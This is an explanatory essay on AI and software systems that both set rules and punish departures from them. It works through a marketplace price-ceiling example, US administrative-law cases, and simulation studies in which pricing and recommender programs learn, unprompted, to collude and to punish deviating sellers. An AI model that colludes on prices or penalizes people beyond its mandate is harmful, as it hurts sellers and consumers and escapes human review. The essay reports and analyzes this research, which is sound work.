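# AI systems that both make decisions and punish deviation from them

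## What it means for one system to decide and to enforce

Some automated systems both set terms that people have to meet and penalize those who do not meet them. Online marketplaces, benefit agencies and social platforms already run such systems, and researchers have begun to test AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) with similar powers. People who disagree with a decision have trouble correcting it when the same body can punish them for departing from it.

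Suppose a marketplace for kitchen goods runs a program that uses past sales to set a maximum price for every product each night. The program sets a maximum of $31 for one model of kettle, and a seller lists it at $34. By nine the next morning, the program has compared the two prices and removed the listing. The seller files a complaint, the program compares the prices again, and the listing stays down. Nobody at the marketplace has looked at the kettle, and the seller has broken no law.

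That short sequence contains five functions.

| Function | What it consists of | In the kettle case |
|---|---|---|
| Making the rule | Fixing what others have to do | Calculating the $31 ceiling |
| Detecting deviation | Finding conduct that departs from the rule | Scanning the listings for higher prices |
| Judging the case | Settling whether the rule covers this conduct and whether anything excuses it | Comparing $34 with $31 |
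| Imposing the sanction | Causing the loss | Removing the listing |
| Hearing the appeal | Reviewing the sanction, with power to reverse it | Comparing the numbers again |

Governments usually divide these jobs among several bodies. The program did all of them in a morning, but it barely judged the case or offered a real appeal. It judged by subtracting the ceiling from the price, so finding that the price was too high and convicting the seller were the same step. A person might have asked whether the kettle came with a spare filter, or whether the night's sales data contained an error. An independent appeal would have needed a reviewer who did not impose the sanction, did not gain from it and could reverse it.

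The $31 ceiling is a decision because it fixes an outcome that others are to follow. Listing at $34 is a deviation, meaning any departure from the decision, whether or not the departure is wrong. Removing the listing is a sanction, a loss the system imposes because of the deviation. The marketplace's enforcement lever is its technical ability to take listings down.

Combined control exists when one system, or one operator acting through it, both makes a decision and imposes the sanction for departing from it, without an outside body having to act in between. Once it is clear that the same party made the rule, the test is whether anyone outside the system must act before the sanction takes effect. In the kettle case, the sanction takes effect without anyone outside the system having to act.

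For that question, an outsider's action counts only if the outsider is free to refuse and refusing would stop the sanction. A marketplace employee who clicks "approve" on each removal is not an outsider, because the employee works for the operator. A payment company that must by contract freeze a seller's balance whenever the marketplace instructs it to is not free to refuse, so it is part of the enforcement lever. A court that might restore the listing eight months later does not change the answer, because it acts after the loss, though it may greatly affect how much harm the arrangement does.

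### Advice, prevention and separate enforcers

A program that only showed the seller that similar kettles sell for about $31 would be giving advice, which the seller could ignore and lose only a few customers. But a marketplace can call a price "recommended" and still penalize sellers who ignore it, for example by moving their listings down its search results.

It is harder to separate punishing a deviation from making it impossible. The marketplace could have built its listing form so that the price field accepts nothing above $31. Lawrence Lessig's *The Constitution of Code* (1997) explains that law and social norms work through the threat of later punishment, while software works immediately, as a brick wall blocks the view. The capped field removes four of the five functions, because nobody has to detect, judge or punish a price that a seller cannot enter, and there is no penalty to appeal.

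Legal theorists have kept the two apart for a related reason. In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, Zsolt Ződi and Mátyás Bódig (2025) argue that guidance is normative only while not complying remains a practical option. They distinguish automating rule-based decisions from using technology that makes violations impossible, such as GPS control that keeps a golf cart on a set path. Combined control belongs with automated decisions, because the kettle seller can still ask $34 and take the consequences.

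The line between preventing conduct and punishing it is not always clear. Jonathan Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, uses "preemption" for designing against unwanted conduct in advance, and takes the example of a speed bump from Lessig. But a driver can still hit a speed bump fast and pay for repairs, which looks more like a penalty than prevention. Zittrain also describes a 2006 patent case in which a Texas court ordered the satellite television company EchoStar to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes that customers already had at home. EchoStar could do this with a software update, although the order was on hold during an appeal when Zittrain wrote. This case is mixed in a different way. It was not combined control, because a court made the decision, but the company controlled the means of enforcement,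 and the update would have worked just as well without a court.

Zittrain worries mainly that when software enforces a rule, whether by preventing an act or punishing it automatically, there is less of the flexibility that lets police and prosecutors drop a case. Mistaken decisions are then enforced as firmly as correct ones. He describes a service, sponsored by the US government, that helped Iranians get around censorship while filtering out pornography. It blocked every site with "ass" in its domain name, including usembassy.state.gov.

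The power to remove listings gives an operator considerably more reach than a capped price field, which governs only what sellers type into it. A marketplace can remove a listing over anything it can observe, including a price on a rival's website, which is the conduct at issue in the dispute over Amazon's price controls.

A rule-maker that depends on a separate enforcer also falls outside the definition. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that AT&T and Verizon had violated data privacy rules after third parties could gain access to users' location data through aggregator companies. It issued more than $100 million in forfeiture orders against the two carriers, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026). The carriers objected that they had never had a jury. On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 for the FCC. Notice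 & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* (2026) explains that it did so in part because a statute guarantees a jury before anyone can enforce the penalties. The government has to sue to collect. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) describes the ruling as resting on the orders' limited effect, since any duty to pay begins only after a fresh trial.

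Under the statute, then, the FCC does not have combined control over the carriers. But Justice Thomas wrote in his dissent that the carriers had complied with an order "that they in good faith believed was obligatory." A sanction still works if people comply because they believe it binds them, so the test must consider what happens in practice as well as what the statute provides.

### Who holds the power, and for what objective

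Discussions of AI and power often conflate two separate questions. One is whether the AI itself holds the power or an operator holds it through the AI. The other is whether deciding and enforcing serve one objective or two.

Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA, wrote in 1976 that a programmer creates universes "for which he alone is the lawgiver." Noam Kolt quotes this remark in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) and argues that it was true until recently. Programmers are now beginning to cede authority to agents that pursue complex goals independently, and Kolt expects these agents to produce and enforce law. An essay from 2000, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, instead emphasized human choice. "People choose how the code does these things," Lessig wrote, and the open question was whether the public would have any part in that choice.

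Both descriptions can fit the same marketplace. Its owner told the program to raise weekly sales, and no human picked the figure of $31. The owner still holds the power as long as she can change the ceiling, restore the listing or switch the program off without more loss or disruption than she can bear. If that becomes harder, perhaps because the staff who once set prices have left and nobody else can do the work, control gradually shifts toward the system without anyone having handed it over. It is therefore more useful to ask who could overrule a particular number than who chose it.

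The question of objectives is about what the system's builders reward. An optimizer is a system that selects actions by how well they score on an objective. If a single optimizer scores both ceilings and removals by the marketplace's commission income, it will tend to remove the $34 kettle when removal raises that income and leave it alone when it does not. The same owner could instead have two objectives, scoring the ceilings on sales and having a separate program judge the cases, scored on how often human reviewers agree with it. The reverse also occurs when a marketplace hires an outside firm to judge cases and pays it for each removal. The firm is a second organization, but it gains only from removals. Counting organizations or programs does not show what each is rewarded for, which is a difficulty for designs that try to build a separation of powers into groups of AI agents.

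### Judges in their own cause

The argument for separating these functions is much older than computers. James Madison wrote in *Federalist 10* (1787) that "no man is allowed to be a judge in his own cause" because interest would bias his judgment and might corrupt his integrity. He thought a body of men was even less fit than a single man to be both judge and party. A program has no money at stake, but its objective can bias it as an interest would. If a judging step scores better when it convicts, it will lean toward conviction.

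In the passage from *The Spirit of the Laws* that the Modern History Sourcebook reprints, Montesquieu is concerned more with how powers are combined than with the judge's temptations. If the judge is also the legislator, he wrote, the subject's life and liberty are exposed to "arbitrary control," since whoever decides the case can also shape the rule. If the judge also holds executive power, he may behave like an oppressor. Liberty Fund's *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers* points out that much of this came from John Locke and contemporary English writers, and that Montesquieu's own contribution was particularly his writing on the judiciary. A disinterested judge would satisfy Madison's objection but not fully satisfy Montesquieu's, because a marketplace program with no stake in any sale could still change the ceiling after seeing the seller's price.

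Modern governments nevertheless rely on agencies that do several of these jobs at once, and American courts have mostly allowed it. The standard authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). A Wisconsin board of practicing physicians had investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee, over allegations that included working under another name and splitting fees. The board then proposed to hold its own hearing on whether to suspend his license. A lower court stopped the hearing, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that combining investigation with adjudication does not by itself violate due process. A challenger must overcome "a presumption of honesty and integrity" in the adjudicators and show a real risk of bias.

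The Court did call the issue "substantial." It noted that federal law generally bars staff who investigate or prosecute a case from advising on its outcome, but exempts the heads of the agency. It also said the risk of bias is too high in some situations, such as when an adjudicator has money at stake. And it left in place a 1955 ruling, *In re Murchison*, against a judge who had questioned witnesses in secret, charged two of them with contempt and then convicted them himself. One problem was that the judge had probably relied on impressions that nobody could test by cross-examination. A program that convicts people using its own undisclosed detection data raises much the same problem.

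*Withrow* supports combined control less than it seems to. Wisconsin's legislature wrote the statute, although it left the board to define much of one offense, conduct "unbecoming" a physician. The board could suspend a license for three months at a time, at most twice in a row, and its actions were open to review. To revoke a license, it had to start a separate action. The Court also based its presumption of honesty on a view of people, repeating an older statement that officials "are assumed to be men of conscience and intellectual discipline." No comparable assumption applies to software, so its operator would have to provide evidence about its errors to justify trusting it. Finally, constitutional due process restrains governments rather than private companies, so a private marketplace can treat a seller in ways that Wisconsin could not treat a doctor.

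The U.S. Supreme Court set a limit in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), a case closer to combined control. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused the investment adviser George Jarkesy of misleading investors in two funds. The SEC's enforcement division prosecuted him, an administrative law judge employed by the SEC heard the case, and the Commission itself reviewed the result and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The SEC had also written the rules that put two of the three antifraud provisions in the case into effect. Jarkesy could go to court afterwards, but the court had to accept the SEC's findings of fact if the record sufficiently supported them.

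In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that a defendant facing civil penalties for securities fraud has a right to a jury. *What SEC v. Jarkesy Means for the Future of Agency Adjudication* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2024) quotes Chief Justice Roberts's objection to concentrating "the roles of prosecutor, judge, and jury" in the executive. *SEC In-House Proceedings* (ABA Banking Journal) reports Justice Sotomayor's warning, in dissent, that the ruling cast doubt on more than 200 statutes under which dozens of agencies impose penalties.

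Despite that language, the holding depends on the kind of claim. Securities fraud claims resemble old common-law suits, which carry a jury right. Congress may still let an agency make the first decision without a jury in a class of matters that includes revenue collection, immigration and the granting of public benefits. The carriers' case of June 2026 depended instead on the effect of the order, which is much closer to the test for combined control. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) calls the case a significant sequel to *Jarkesy*.

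### Three borderline cases

A large mail provider has combined control over companies that send mail in bulk if it sets conditions for them, rejects messages that don't meet those conditions and handles the complaints itself. It then performs all five functions, and no outsider has to act. This is combined control even if nearly everyone who receives mail is glad of it. A sender's outside option, meaning what it would get by dealing elsewhere, is also poor, since it cannot choose which provider its customers use. Someone who sets up a spam filter on her own laptop does not have combined control, because she demands nothing of the senders and only declines to read their messages. Zittrain counts a well-configured e-mail program among the forms of self-defense that make public intervention unnecessary.

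Whether a speed camera system both decides and enforces depends partly on what happens when a driver ignores the ticket. If the ticket is only an accusation, the authority, like the FCC, must prove its case in court before it can take money from a driver who refuses to pay. But if an unanswered ticket automatically becomes a debt, no outside body has to act, and the driver must start a case to prevent the loss. It also depends on who made the rule. The functions stay partly separate when a local police force enforces a national speed limit. A town has combined control if it sets its own limit, runs the camera, turns unanswered tickets into debts and keeps the fines, and it also has the financial interest that the Court in *Withrow* treated as intolerable in a judge.

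The smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and holds assets, is the hardest of the three to classify. Take a loan under which the borrower deposits cryptocurrency and must keep its value at 150% of the debt. If the market falls and the borrower adds nothing, the program sells the deposit. In many such schemes an outsider has to trigger the sale. The arrangement can still meet the definition, because the program rewards whoever triggers the sale first, so one person's refusal doesn't prevent it. Whether this is combined control depends on who can change the 150% figure. If the developers can raise it to 170% overnight and so put existing borrowers in breach, they hold both the power to decide and the power to enforce. If the borrower and lender negotiated the figure and nobody can change it, the program is only carrying out their agreement.

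## How the power to punish widens what a system can decide

A marketplace that can only recommend prices will mostly get the prices that sellers would have chosen anyway. If it can also remove listings, it can hold sellers to prices that cost them money. We can work out how much money with a short calculation that economists use to analyze crime.

The economist Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated law enforcement as a set of public choices. Spending on police and courts helps determine the chance of catching and convicting an offender, and the public also chooses the size and form of the punishment. The kettle seller faces the same quantities. Let *g* be what she gains by charging more than the ceiling, *p* the chance that the program catches and punishes her, and *L* the loss she then suffers. Complying leaves her where she was. Deviating brings her *g* for certain and costs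 her *L* with probability *p*, so on average she comes out ahead by *g* − *pL*. She complies when that figure is zero or less, which gives the basic condition:

*g* ≤ *p* × *L*

This seller cares only about her average earnings. A more cautious seller would comply under a weaker threat, and one who thought the ceiling outrageous might defy it even at a loss. Her choice also depends on how likely and how large she expects the loss to be, so a bluff works as long as she believes it.

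Because only the product of *p* and *L* matters, an operator with poor detection can compensate by imposing heavier losses. A 5% chance of losing $2,000 deters as much as a 50% chance of losing $200. Wrongful punishment weakens the threat because obedience no longer guarantees safety. If the program punishes obedient sellers with probability *q*, the condition tightens to *g* ≤ (*p* − *q*) × *L*. An operator therefore has some reason to avoid mistakes, but only once they are frequent enough that sellers stop complying.

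### The most a participant can lose

So far it looks as if the operator could enforce anything by raising *L*. It can't, because the seller can leave. Suppose the program has caught her. If she complies from now on, staying in the marketplace for the next year is worth *V* to her, and her outside option is worth *U*. Accepting the penalty and staying leaves her with *V* − *L*, while leaving gives her *U*. She leaves as soon as *L* exceeds *V* − *U*, so *V* − *U* is the most she can lose, however large the fine on paper. The condition becomes:

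*g* ≤ *p* × (*V* − *U*)

Suppose the seller wants to charge $34, which earns her $1,000 a month. She earns $900 under a $31 price ceiling, $700 under a $28 ceiling, and $400 under a $25 ceiling. Selling through her own website would earn her $600 a month. The marketplace's heaviest sanction is to remove her for a year.

| Ceiling | Gain from one month of deviating | Most she can lose over the year | Monthly chance of detection needed |
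|---|---|---|---|
| $31 | $100 | $3,600 | About 3% |
| $28 | $300 | $1,200 | 25% |
| $25 | $600 | Nothing, since she is better off leaving | No chance is high enough |

Lowering the ceiling from $31 to $28 weakens the threat in two ways. The seller gains three times as much by deviating, and she has only a third as much to lose, because staying in the marketplace is worth less to her under a lower ceiling. A $5,000 fine would not help, because she would move to her website instead of paying it, which would leave her $1,200 worse off.

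Now suppose she has no website and could earn only $200 a month elsewhere. Under the $25 ceiling she has $2,400 to lose over the year, and a 25% chance of detection is enough to make her comply. The marketplace can enforce a harsher decision because her alternative is worse, even though it is no better at catching or punishing her. Alternatives can also get worse over time, partly through the operator's own actions.

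Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, found a related pattern in simulations of two competing platforms whose software learned what to charge buyers and sellers. When staying out of the market became more attractive to users, the platforms generally colluded less, with exceptions at some parameter values. When users got more value from one another's presence on a platform, the platforms colluded considerably more. This support is indirect because the platforms set prices for their users but did not punish them.

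The limit also applies only if a seller who leaves takes everything with her. If the marketplace is holding $4,000 of her sales revenue and can keep it when she leaves, she can lose that money as well. A government that can seize wages or tax refunds faces hardly any limit of this kind, because few people can leave its reach.

### Choosing the target and the penalty together

Without a threat, the seller would follow only ceilings of $34 or more, which cost her nothing. The marketplace could pay her $300 a month to accept a $28 ceiling, but paying 1,000 such sellers would cost $300,000 a month. A threat that works is much cheaper, because the marketplace has to carry it out only against the sellers who deviate. The power to punish therefore widens what the system can decide, because it gets sellers to follow ceilings that none of them would otherwise accept without payment.

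An optimizer that chooses the penalty as well as the ceiling can enforce ceilings that it otherwise couldn't. Suppose that one program sets the ceilings while somebody else has fixed the penalty at a month's removal. Under a $28 ceiling, a month's removal costs the seller $100, which can never outweigh a gain of $300, so the program has to set a higher ceiling. An optimizer that controls both can keep the $28 ceiling and lengthen the removal to a year. This can happen even if nobody wanted harsh penalties, because the ceiling with the best score can't be enforced without one.

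An independent judge would add a term to the condition. If *a* is the chance that the judge upholds a removal, the seller complies when *g* ≤ *a* × *p* × *L*. Suppose the program catches half of all deviations. Under the $28 ceiling, the threat is worth $600 a month if every catch leads to removal, which is twice what the seller gains by deviating. If the judge upheld only 40% of removals, the threat would fall to $240 and the seller would deviate. Under the $31 ceiling, the seller would still comply with the same judge in place, because the threat would be worth $720 against a gain of $100. A real judge would probably also be more willing to uphold removals under a reasonable ceiling than under a severe one. Under combined control, *a* is always 1, whatever the merits of the decision.

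Researchers have built systems that choose the target and the penalty together. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) includes an experiment very similar to the kettle program. A platform learns a rule that sets a price ceiling based on the prices two sellers submit. It shows buyers every seller at or below the ceiling and hides the others, who sell nothing. To test a rule, the platform commits to it while the sellers' pricing programs learn how to respond. The researchers then freeze those programs and measure the outcome. For comparison, a random search tried 10,000 rules and kept the one with the highest consumer surplus, which is the difference between what purchases are worth to buyers and what buyers pay.

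Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, used the same approach to design "buy boxes", the parts of a shopping site that promote particular offers. Their learned rules prevented the sellers' programs from settling on collusive prices. Consumers still did well when the sellers behaved differently or had costs outside the range used in training. A system that controls both the target and the penalty can evidently serve buyers when its objective is their welfare.

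### How pricing programs learned to punish

Sellers can also punish one another without a platform. Imagine two sellers who each earn $10 a day while both keep their prices high. One could undercut the other and earn $16 for a day, but a price war would follow and leave each with $6 a day from then on. The gain from deviating is $6, and the loss is $4 on every later day. If the discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar that arrives tomorrow, the later losses add up to $4 × δ/(1 − δ) in today's money. High prices last if this is at least $6, which requires δ to be at least 0.6. This is the compliance condition again, with certain detection and a loss that consists entirely of worse treatment in future.

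The folk theorem, a result in game theory, generalizes the example. As Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including ones that give each player more than his "min-max" payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold him when he responds as well as he can. This payoff corresponds to the kettle seller's outside option, since no threat can make someone accept less than he can secure for himself.

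In 2020, economists found that simple pricing programs could learn this kind of punishment unaided. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had programs set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table with one entry for every combination of situation and action. Each entry estimates how much the action will earn in the long run. In pricing experiments the situation is usually the set of prices that all the sellers charged in the previous round. After each round the program revises one entry:

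new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how fast new experience replaces old. The programs choose some prices at random at first, and do so less often as the table improves. Because the table has separate entries for "both prices were high" and "the rival's price was low", a program can learn to charge a high price in the first case and a low price in the second. A rival that cuts its price then faces retaliation, even though no programmer wrote a rule to retaliate.

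The programs consistently reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one deviated, a limited period of punishment followed, and then the programs gradually returned to cooperating. Calvano and colleagues got similar results when they varied costs, demand, the number of sellers and the amount of uncertainty.

Later work has made the finding look less robust. In their April 2025 review, Bichler and colleagues say the threat from self-learning programs is still disputed. They cite Abada and colleagues, who found no collusion when Q-learning programs explored enough, and Eschenbaum and colleagues, who found that collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to a different market. There is also little evidence that sellers use Q-learning much. Lambin's result is the review's strongest challenge to the idea that punishment keeps prices high.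 He found that Q-learning can produce high prices even when the programs keep no record of past prices. Such programs cannot respond to a rival's price cut, so high prices alone do not prove punishment.

Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, mentions theoretical models in which better forecasts have the opposite effect, encouraging firms to undercut a cartel when they expect high demand. This follows from the compliance condition, because a forecast of a busy week raises the gain from deviating that week, while the punishment comes later, in ordinary weeks.

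There is less evidence from real markets, but Assad and colleagues, whose study Bichler and colleagues summarize, looked at German gas stations. Where two stations shared a local market and both adopted pricing software, margins rose by 28%, while stations without a local competitor did not change their prices. Better forecasting alone is unlikely to explain this difference, but the result doesn't show whether the programs were punishing each other. The simulations show only that an optimizer with no instruction to punish can end up doing so because punishing is profitable. Researchers have since looked for similar behavior in agents built on language models.

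### A platform that favors high prices

A price war is an expensive way to punish, because the seller who retaliates gives up profit too. A platform can punish a seller more cheaply by showing it to fewer people and giving the lost sales to someone else. Amazon sellers have reported this kind of loss.

Xu, Lee and Tan (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition*, simulated such a platform with three sellers and a recommender system that showed each consumer a ranked list of two of the three products. They based the consumers' behavior on a model of search and purchase estimated from 35,769 observations of hotel listings on Expedia. They used only data from customers who had seen the hotels in random order, so that Expedia's ranking would not distort the estimates. Each seller used Q-learning to maximize its own revenue, with a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, and could choose among ten prices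 between 0.5 and 2.59, in the units of the dataset.

For each consumer, the recommender simulated the consumer's likely response to each of the six possible ordered pairs of products and showed the pair with the best score. In one version the score was expected revenue, which matters to a platform that takes a commission. In another it was consumer utility, meaning the value of the purchase minus the effort of searching. A third version showed products at random, as a baseline. Xu and colleagues ran each version 50 times for three million rounds and averaged the last thousand rounds.

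| What the recommender maximized | Average price | Sellers' revenue | Consumer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.38 | 0.258 | 0.375 |
| Nothing (random display) | 1.66 | 0.216 | 0.477 |
| Consumer utility | 0.91 | 0.117 | 0.651 |

According to Xu and colleagues, the high price lasts because a seller who leaves it loses exposure. The platform shows all three sellers equally while they charge the high price. If one changes its price, the platform expects less revenue from showing that seller and shows the other two more often. The deviating seller's revenue drops, and its program learns to return to the high price. The other two earn more than before, so they have no reason to follow it. This punishment hurts only the deviating seller, unlike a price war, which hurts every seller for a while.

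The recommender punishes sellers even though nobody programmed it to. It scores each pair of products on current prices and keeps no record of what sellers charged before. It doesn't announce a target price, so sellers discover the target by losing exposure when they depart from it. A seller who complained could not point to a rule or a decision to punish. This is an unusual case of combined control, because a single ranking calculation both sets the price sellers have to charge and takes sales from those who charge something else.

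The main results held when Xu and colleagues replaced Q-learning with simpler programs that do not look beyond the current round. This suggests that the platform's control of exposure keeps prices high even when sellers cannot carry out the patient retaliation that the folk theorem requires.

However, the sellers in this model cannot leave the platform, so the outside-option limit does not apply. A seller with a good alternative might respond to reduced exposure by going elsewhere. The model also assumes that the platform knows the distribution of consumers' tastes exactly, which no real platform does. And the result holds only if expensive products bring in more revenue than cheap ones, as they did with the tastes that Xu and colleagues estimated for hotel customers.

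### A platform that breaks up high prices

Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied the opposite use of the same power, asking whether a platform could stop sellers from keeping prices high by deciding which of them to show. Their 2020 discussion paper of the same title had set out the theory and a large set of simulations. In their model, sellers with equal costs and somewhat different products repeatedly set prices on the only platform available, and consumers can buy only what the platform shows them.

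Their simpler rule, "price-directed prominence", shows consumers only the sellers with the lowest prices. It considers current prices alone and treats all sellers alike. If the sellers are competing, they cut their prices to cost to get on display, and consumers benefit as long as they can see more than about 37% of the products. A cartel of patient sellers can survive the rule, though. Its members all charge the same price, so each gets its share of the display over time, and anyone who undercuts the others still sets off a price war. Prices fall a little, but consumers lose more from the reduced choice than they gain from the lower prices.

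The more elaborate rule, "dynamic price-directed prominence", depends on what happened in earlier rounds. In the first round, the platform shows only the cheapest seller. That seller keeps its place in later rounds unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a fixed margin. The rule openly treats sellers unequally, since a rival who is cheaper by less than the margin stays hidden.

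This inequality takes away the cartel's means of punishment. Suppose that two sellers share a cartel profit of $100 a round, $50 each on average. One of them cuts its price slightly, takes the display place and earns almost $100. Normally the other would respond with a price war, but now it has to undercut by more than the margin to win the place back. If the deviating seller sets its price no higher than the margin, its rival would have to charge less than zero, so the deviating seller can keep the place forever. If the margin is wide enough for it to earn at least $50 a round at that price, deviating is more profitable than colluding, however patient the sellers are. Either seller could do this, so the cartel would have to give each of them more than half of the total profit, which is impossible. A similar argument rules out every other agreement on prices above cost.

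In the 2020 simulations, two Q-learning sellers chose among fifteen prices between 1 (their cost) and 2.1. Johnson and colleagues ran each market until neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds, and repeated this 1,000 times. When the products were fairly distinct and the platform did not intervene, the sellers charged 1.68 on average, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the full cartel price of 1.93.

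| Change in consumer surplus | Fairly distinct products | Close substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest prices shown, all consumers | −7% | +35% |
| Dynamic rule, best share of consumers | +25% | +75% |

The dynamic rule worked best when the platform applied it to nearly all consumers (96% for distinct products and 99% for close substitutes). At 100%, much of the benefit suddenly disappeared. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to a learning problem. A hidden seller with no sales earns nothing across a wide range of prices, so its program gets no signal that a lower price would end the penalty. When they let the programs keep track of which seller held the advantage, the drop disappeared and the best gain for distinct products rose to 50%.

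The results also depended on how the programs learned. Johnson and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning settings for two sellers of distinct products, with each rule applied to 70% of consumers. The dynamic rule raised consumer surplus with 68% of the combinations, and the simpler rule with 13%. With three sellers, the figures were 98% and 0%. In the published 2023 article, they keep the main conclusion that low prices may require rules that take account of past behavior and treat sellers unequally, because such rules stop the programs from taking turns and dividing the profits.

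### Whether the objective is the whole problem

In both models, the platform influences prices by controlling which sellers consumers see. This control raised prices when the platform maximized revenue and lowered them when it favored consumers. One could conclude that combining decision and enforcement is not a problem and that people should worry only about the objective. Xu and colleagues provide good evidence for this view, because they also tested mixtures of revenue and consumer utility and found that prices moved steadily in one direction as they shifted the weight between the two.

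An independent judge could even do harm. The dynamic rule hides sellers who have done nothing wrong, some of whom may charge slightly less than the seller on display. A judge who reinstated them all would treat each one fairly but would also restore the conditions that let the cartel survive.

But Xu and colleagues also tested the effect of the penalty separately. They kept the recommender's objective fixed at consumer utility and changed how many of the three products it showed. When it showed one, a seller left out lost every sale, and the average price was 0.69. When it showed two, the average price was 0.91. When it showed all three, a seller could lose only its position in the list, and the average price was 1.31, nearly twice as high as with one. (Consumers were best off with two products, since seeing only one left them too little choice.) The strength of the penalty therefore limits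 how far a platform can push sellers in the direction its objective favors. A platform with a bad objective would presumably do less damage if it could impose only a weak penalty.

An objective that is good for one group can also harm another. With the utility-maximizing recommender, sellers earned 46% less than under random display. Perhaps they had been earning too much, but in the model they cannot dispute that, appeal to anyone, or leave.

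The objective can also vary within a single platform. In the *Supplement to "Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms"* (2023), Johnson and colleagues consider a platform that takes a share of sellers' revenue. If its only goal is to maximize commissions and sellers' costs are close to zero, both steering rules reduce its income because they drive prices down toward cost. If costs are high enough, prices without steering are above the level that maximizes revenue, and the platform can gain by pushing them down. A commercial platform could therefore have good reason to lower prices in one product category and keep them high in another.

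The platform might still accept lower commissions per customer if low prices brought in more customers. Johnson and colleagues calculated that it would break even if each 1% gain in consumer surplus attracted about 0.3% more shoppers under the simpler rule with close substitutes, or about 2% more under the dynamic rule with distinct products. Whether the platform uses its power to punish for or against consumers may then depend on how readily shoppers switch sites, which can change from year to year.

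Under combined control, a platform can reverse the lever's direction by changing its ranking software, without anyone else's agreement. Sellers and buyers would have to infer the new objective from prices and lost sales. A judge in the kettle marketplace would not need to know the objective. If she upheld removals at $31 and refused them at $28, the lower ceiling would fail whether the owner had set it to help buyers or to drive out a competitor.

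## How combined control can reinforce itself

The kettle calculations used fixed values for what the seller could earn elsewhere and how likely the marketplace was to catch her. Both can change over time, partly because of the punishments. In a self-reinforcing loop, using a power increases the power available for the next use. Under combined control, such loops can operate through money, data, correction and exit.

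### Four loops

Fines can reinforce the marketplace's control if it keeps the money. The fines pay for more frequent price scans, which catch more deviations and bring in more fines. In a real example, the penalty fund of Michigan's unemployment agency grew while its software accused claimants of fraud. But if the threat of a fine deters every seller, the marketplace collects nothing. An operator that depends on fines earns the most from a price ceiling that some sellers keep breaking, so it has a reason to choose its decisions for the penalties they will bring in.

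For the data loop, suppose the marketplace can check only a tenth of its sellers each night and picks those with the most past violations. It finds new violations only among the sellers it checks, so their records grow longer and it picks them again. Sellers it never checks keep clean records whatever they charge. The operator builds up evidence that its targets deserve the attention, and nobody else has the data to contradict it.

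Whether errors get corrected depends on how the system treats decisions that nobody appeals. Suppose it removes 1,000 listings in a month, 100 of them wrongly. Most of the wronged sellers decide that the listing isn't worth a day of paperwork, and only ten win an appeal. If the system counts every other removal as correct, it reports 99% accuracy when the true figure is 90%. It then learns from the 90 hidden errors as correct examples, and the operator sees no reason to pay for more reviewers.

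Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, that AI could make this worse by overloading the appeals process. Anyone can now produce plausible appeals in bulk, while the staff who read them have limited time. They predict that overloaded agencies will be tempted to require more complicated forms or charge for faster handling, and that people with few resources will give up first. Their evidence covers only the overload, and it predates the technology. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local offices with records requests, and Maricopa County had to move staff away from running elections.

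In the exit loop, sanctions damage the alternatives. Suppose the marketplace removes sellers who also list on a smaller rival site. Sellers abandon the rival to protect their listings, and shoppers stop visiting it because they find less there. The rival is now a worse option for sellers who might want to leave the marketplace, so they will put up with a larger penalty before leaving. The next seller then has even more reason to drop the rival.

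Outsiders can interrupt some of these feedback loops fairly easily. If fines go to a general treasury, they don't pay for more scans, and a reviewer who examines removals that nobody appealed will find some of the errors that appeals miss.

### A model of enforcement capacity

Whether a loop actually runs away depends on what the operator loses in each round as well as what it gains. Let capacity be the number of cases an operator can pursue in one round, perhaps a year. Measure the yield of enforcement in the same units, so that pursuing 1,000 cases would pay for 1,000 more if the operator reinvested everything. Let *k* be the share of the yield that it turns into new capacity, and *d* the share of existing capacity that it loses to exit, appeals and courts. Then:

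capacity next round = (1 − *d* + *k*) × capacity now

With *k* = 0.3, the result depends on the losses:

| Round | Capacity if *d* = 0.1 | Capacity if *d* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 950 |
| 2 | 1,440 | 903 |
| 3 | 1,728 | 857 |
| 4 | 2,074 | 815 |

Capacity grows by 20% a round in the first case, doubling in about four rounds, and shrinks by 5% a round in the second, halving in about fourteen. The operator reinvests the same share in both cases, so we can't tell whether enforcement will grow from the fact that penalties fund it.

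The model treats money, data and staff as one quantity, although a court can confiscate fines without erasing what a program has learned. It also spreads losses evenly over time, while a lawsuit may cause none for years and then shut everything down. More capacity doesn't by itself let an operator impose heavier losses, because those still depend on what people would get by leaving.

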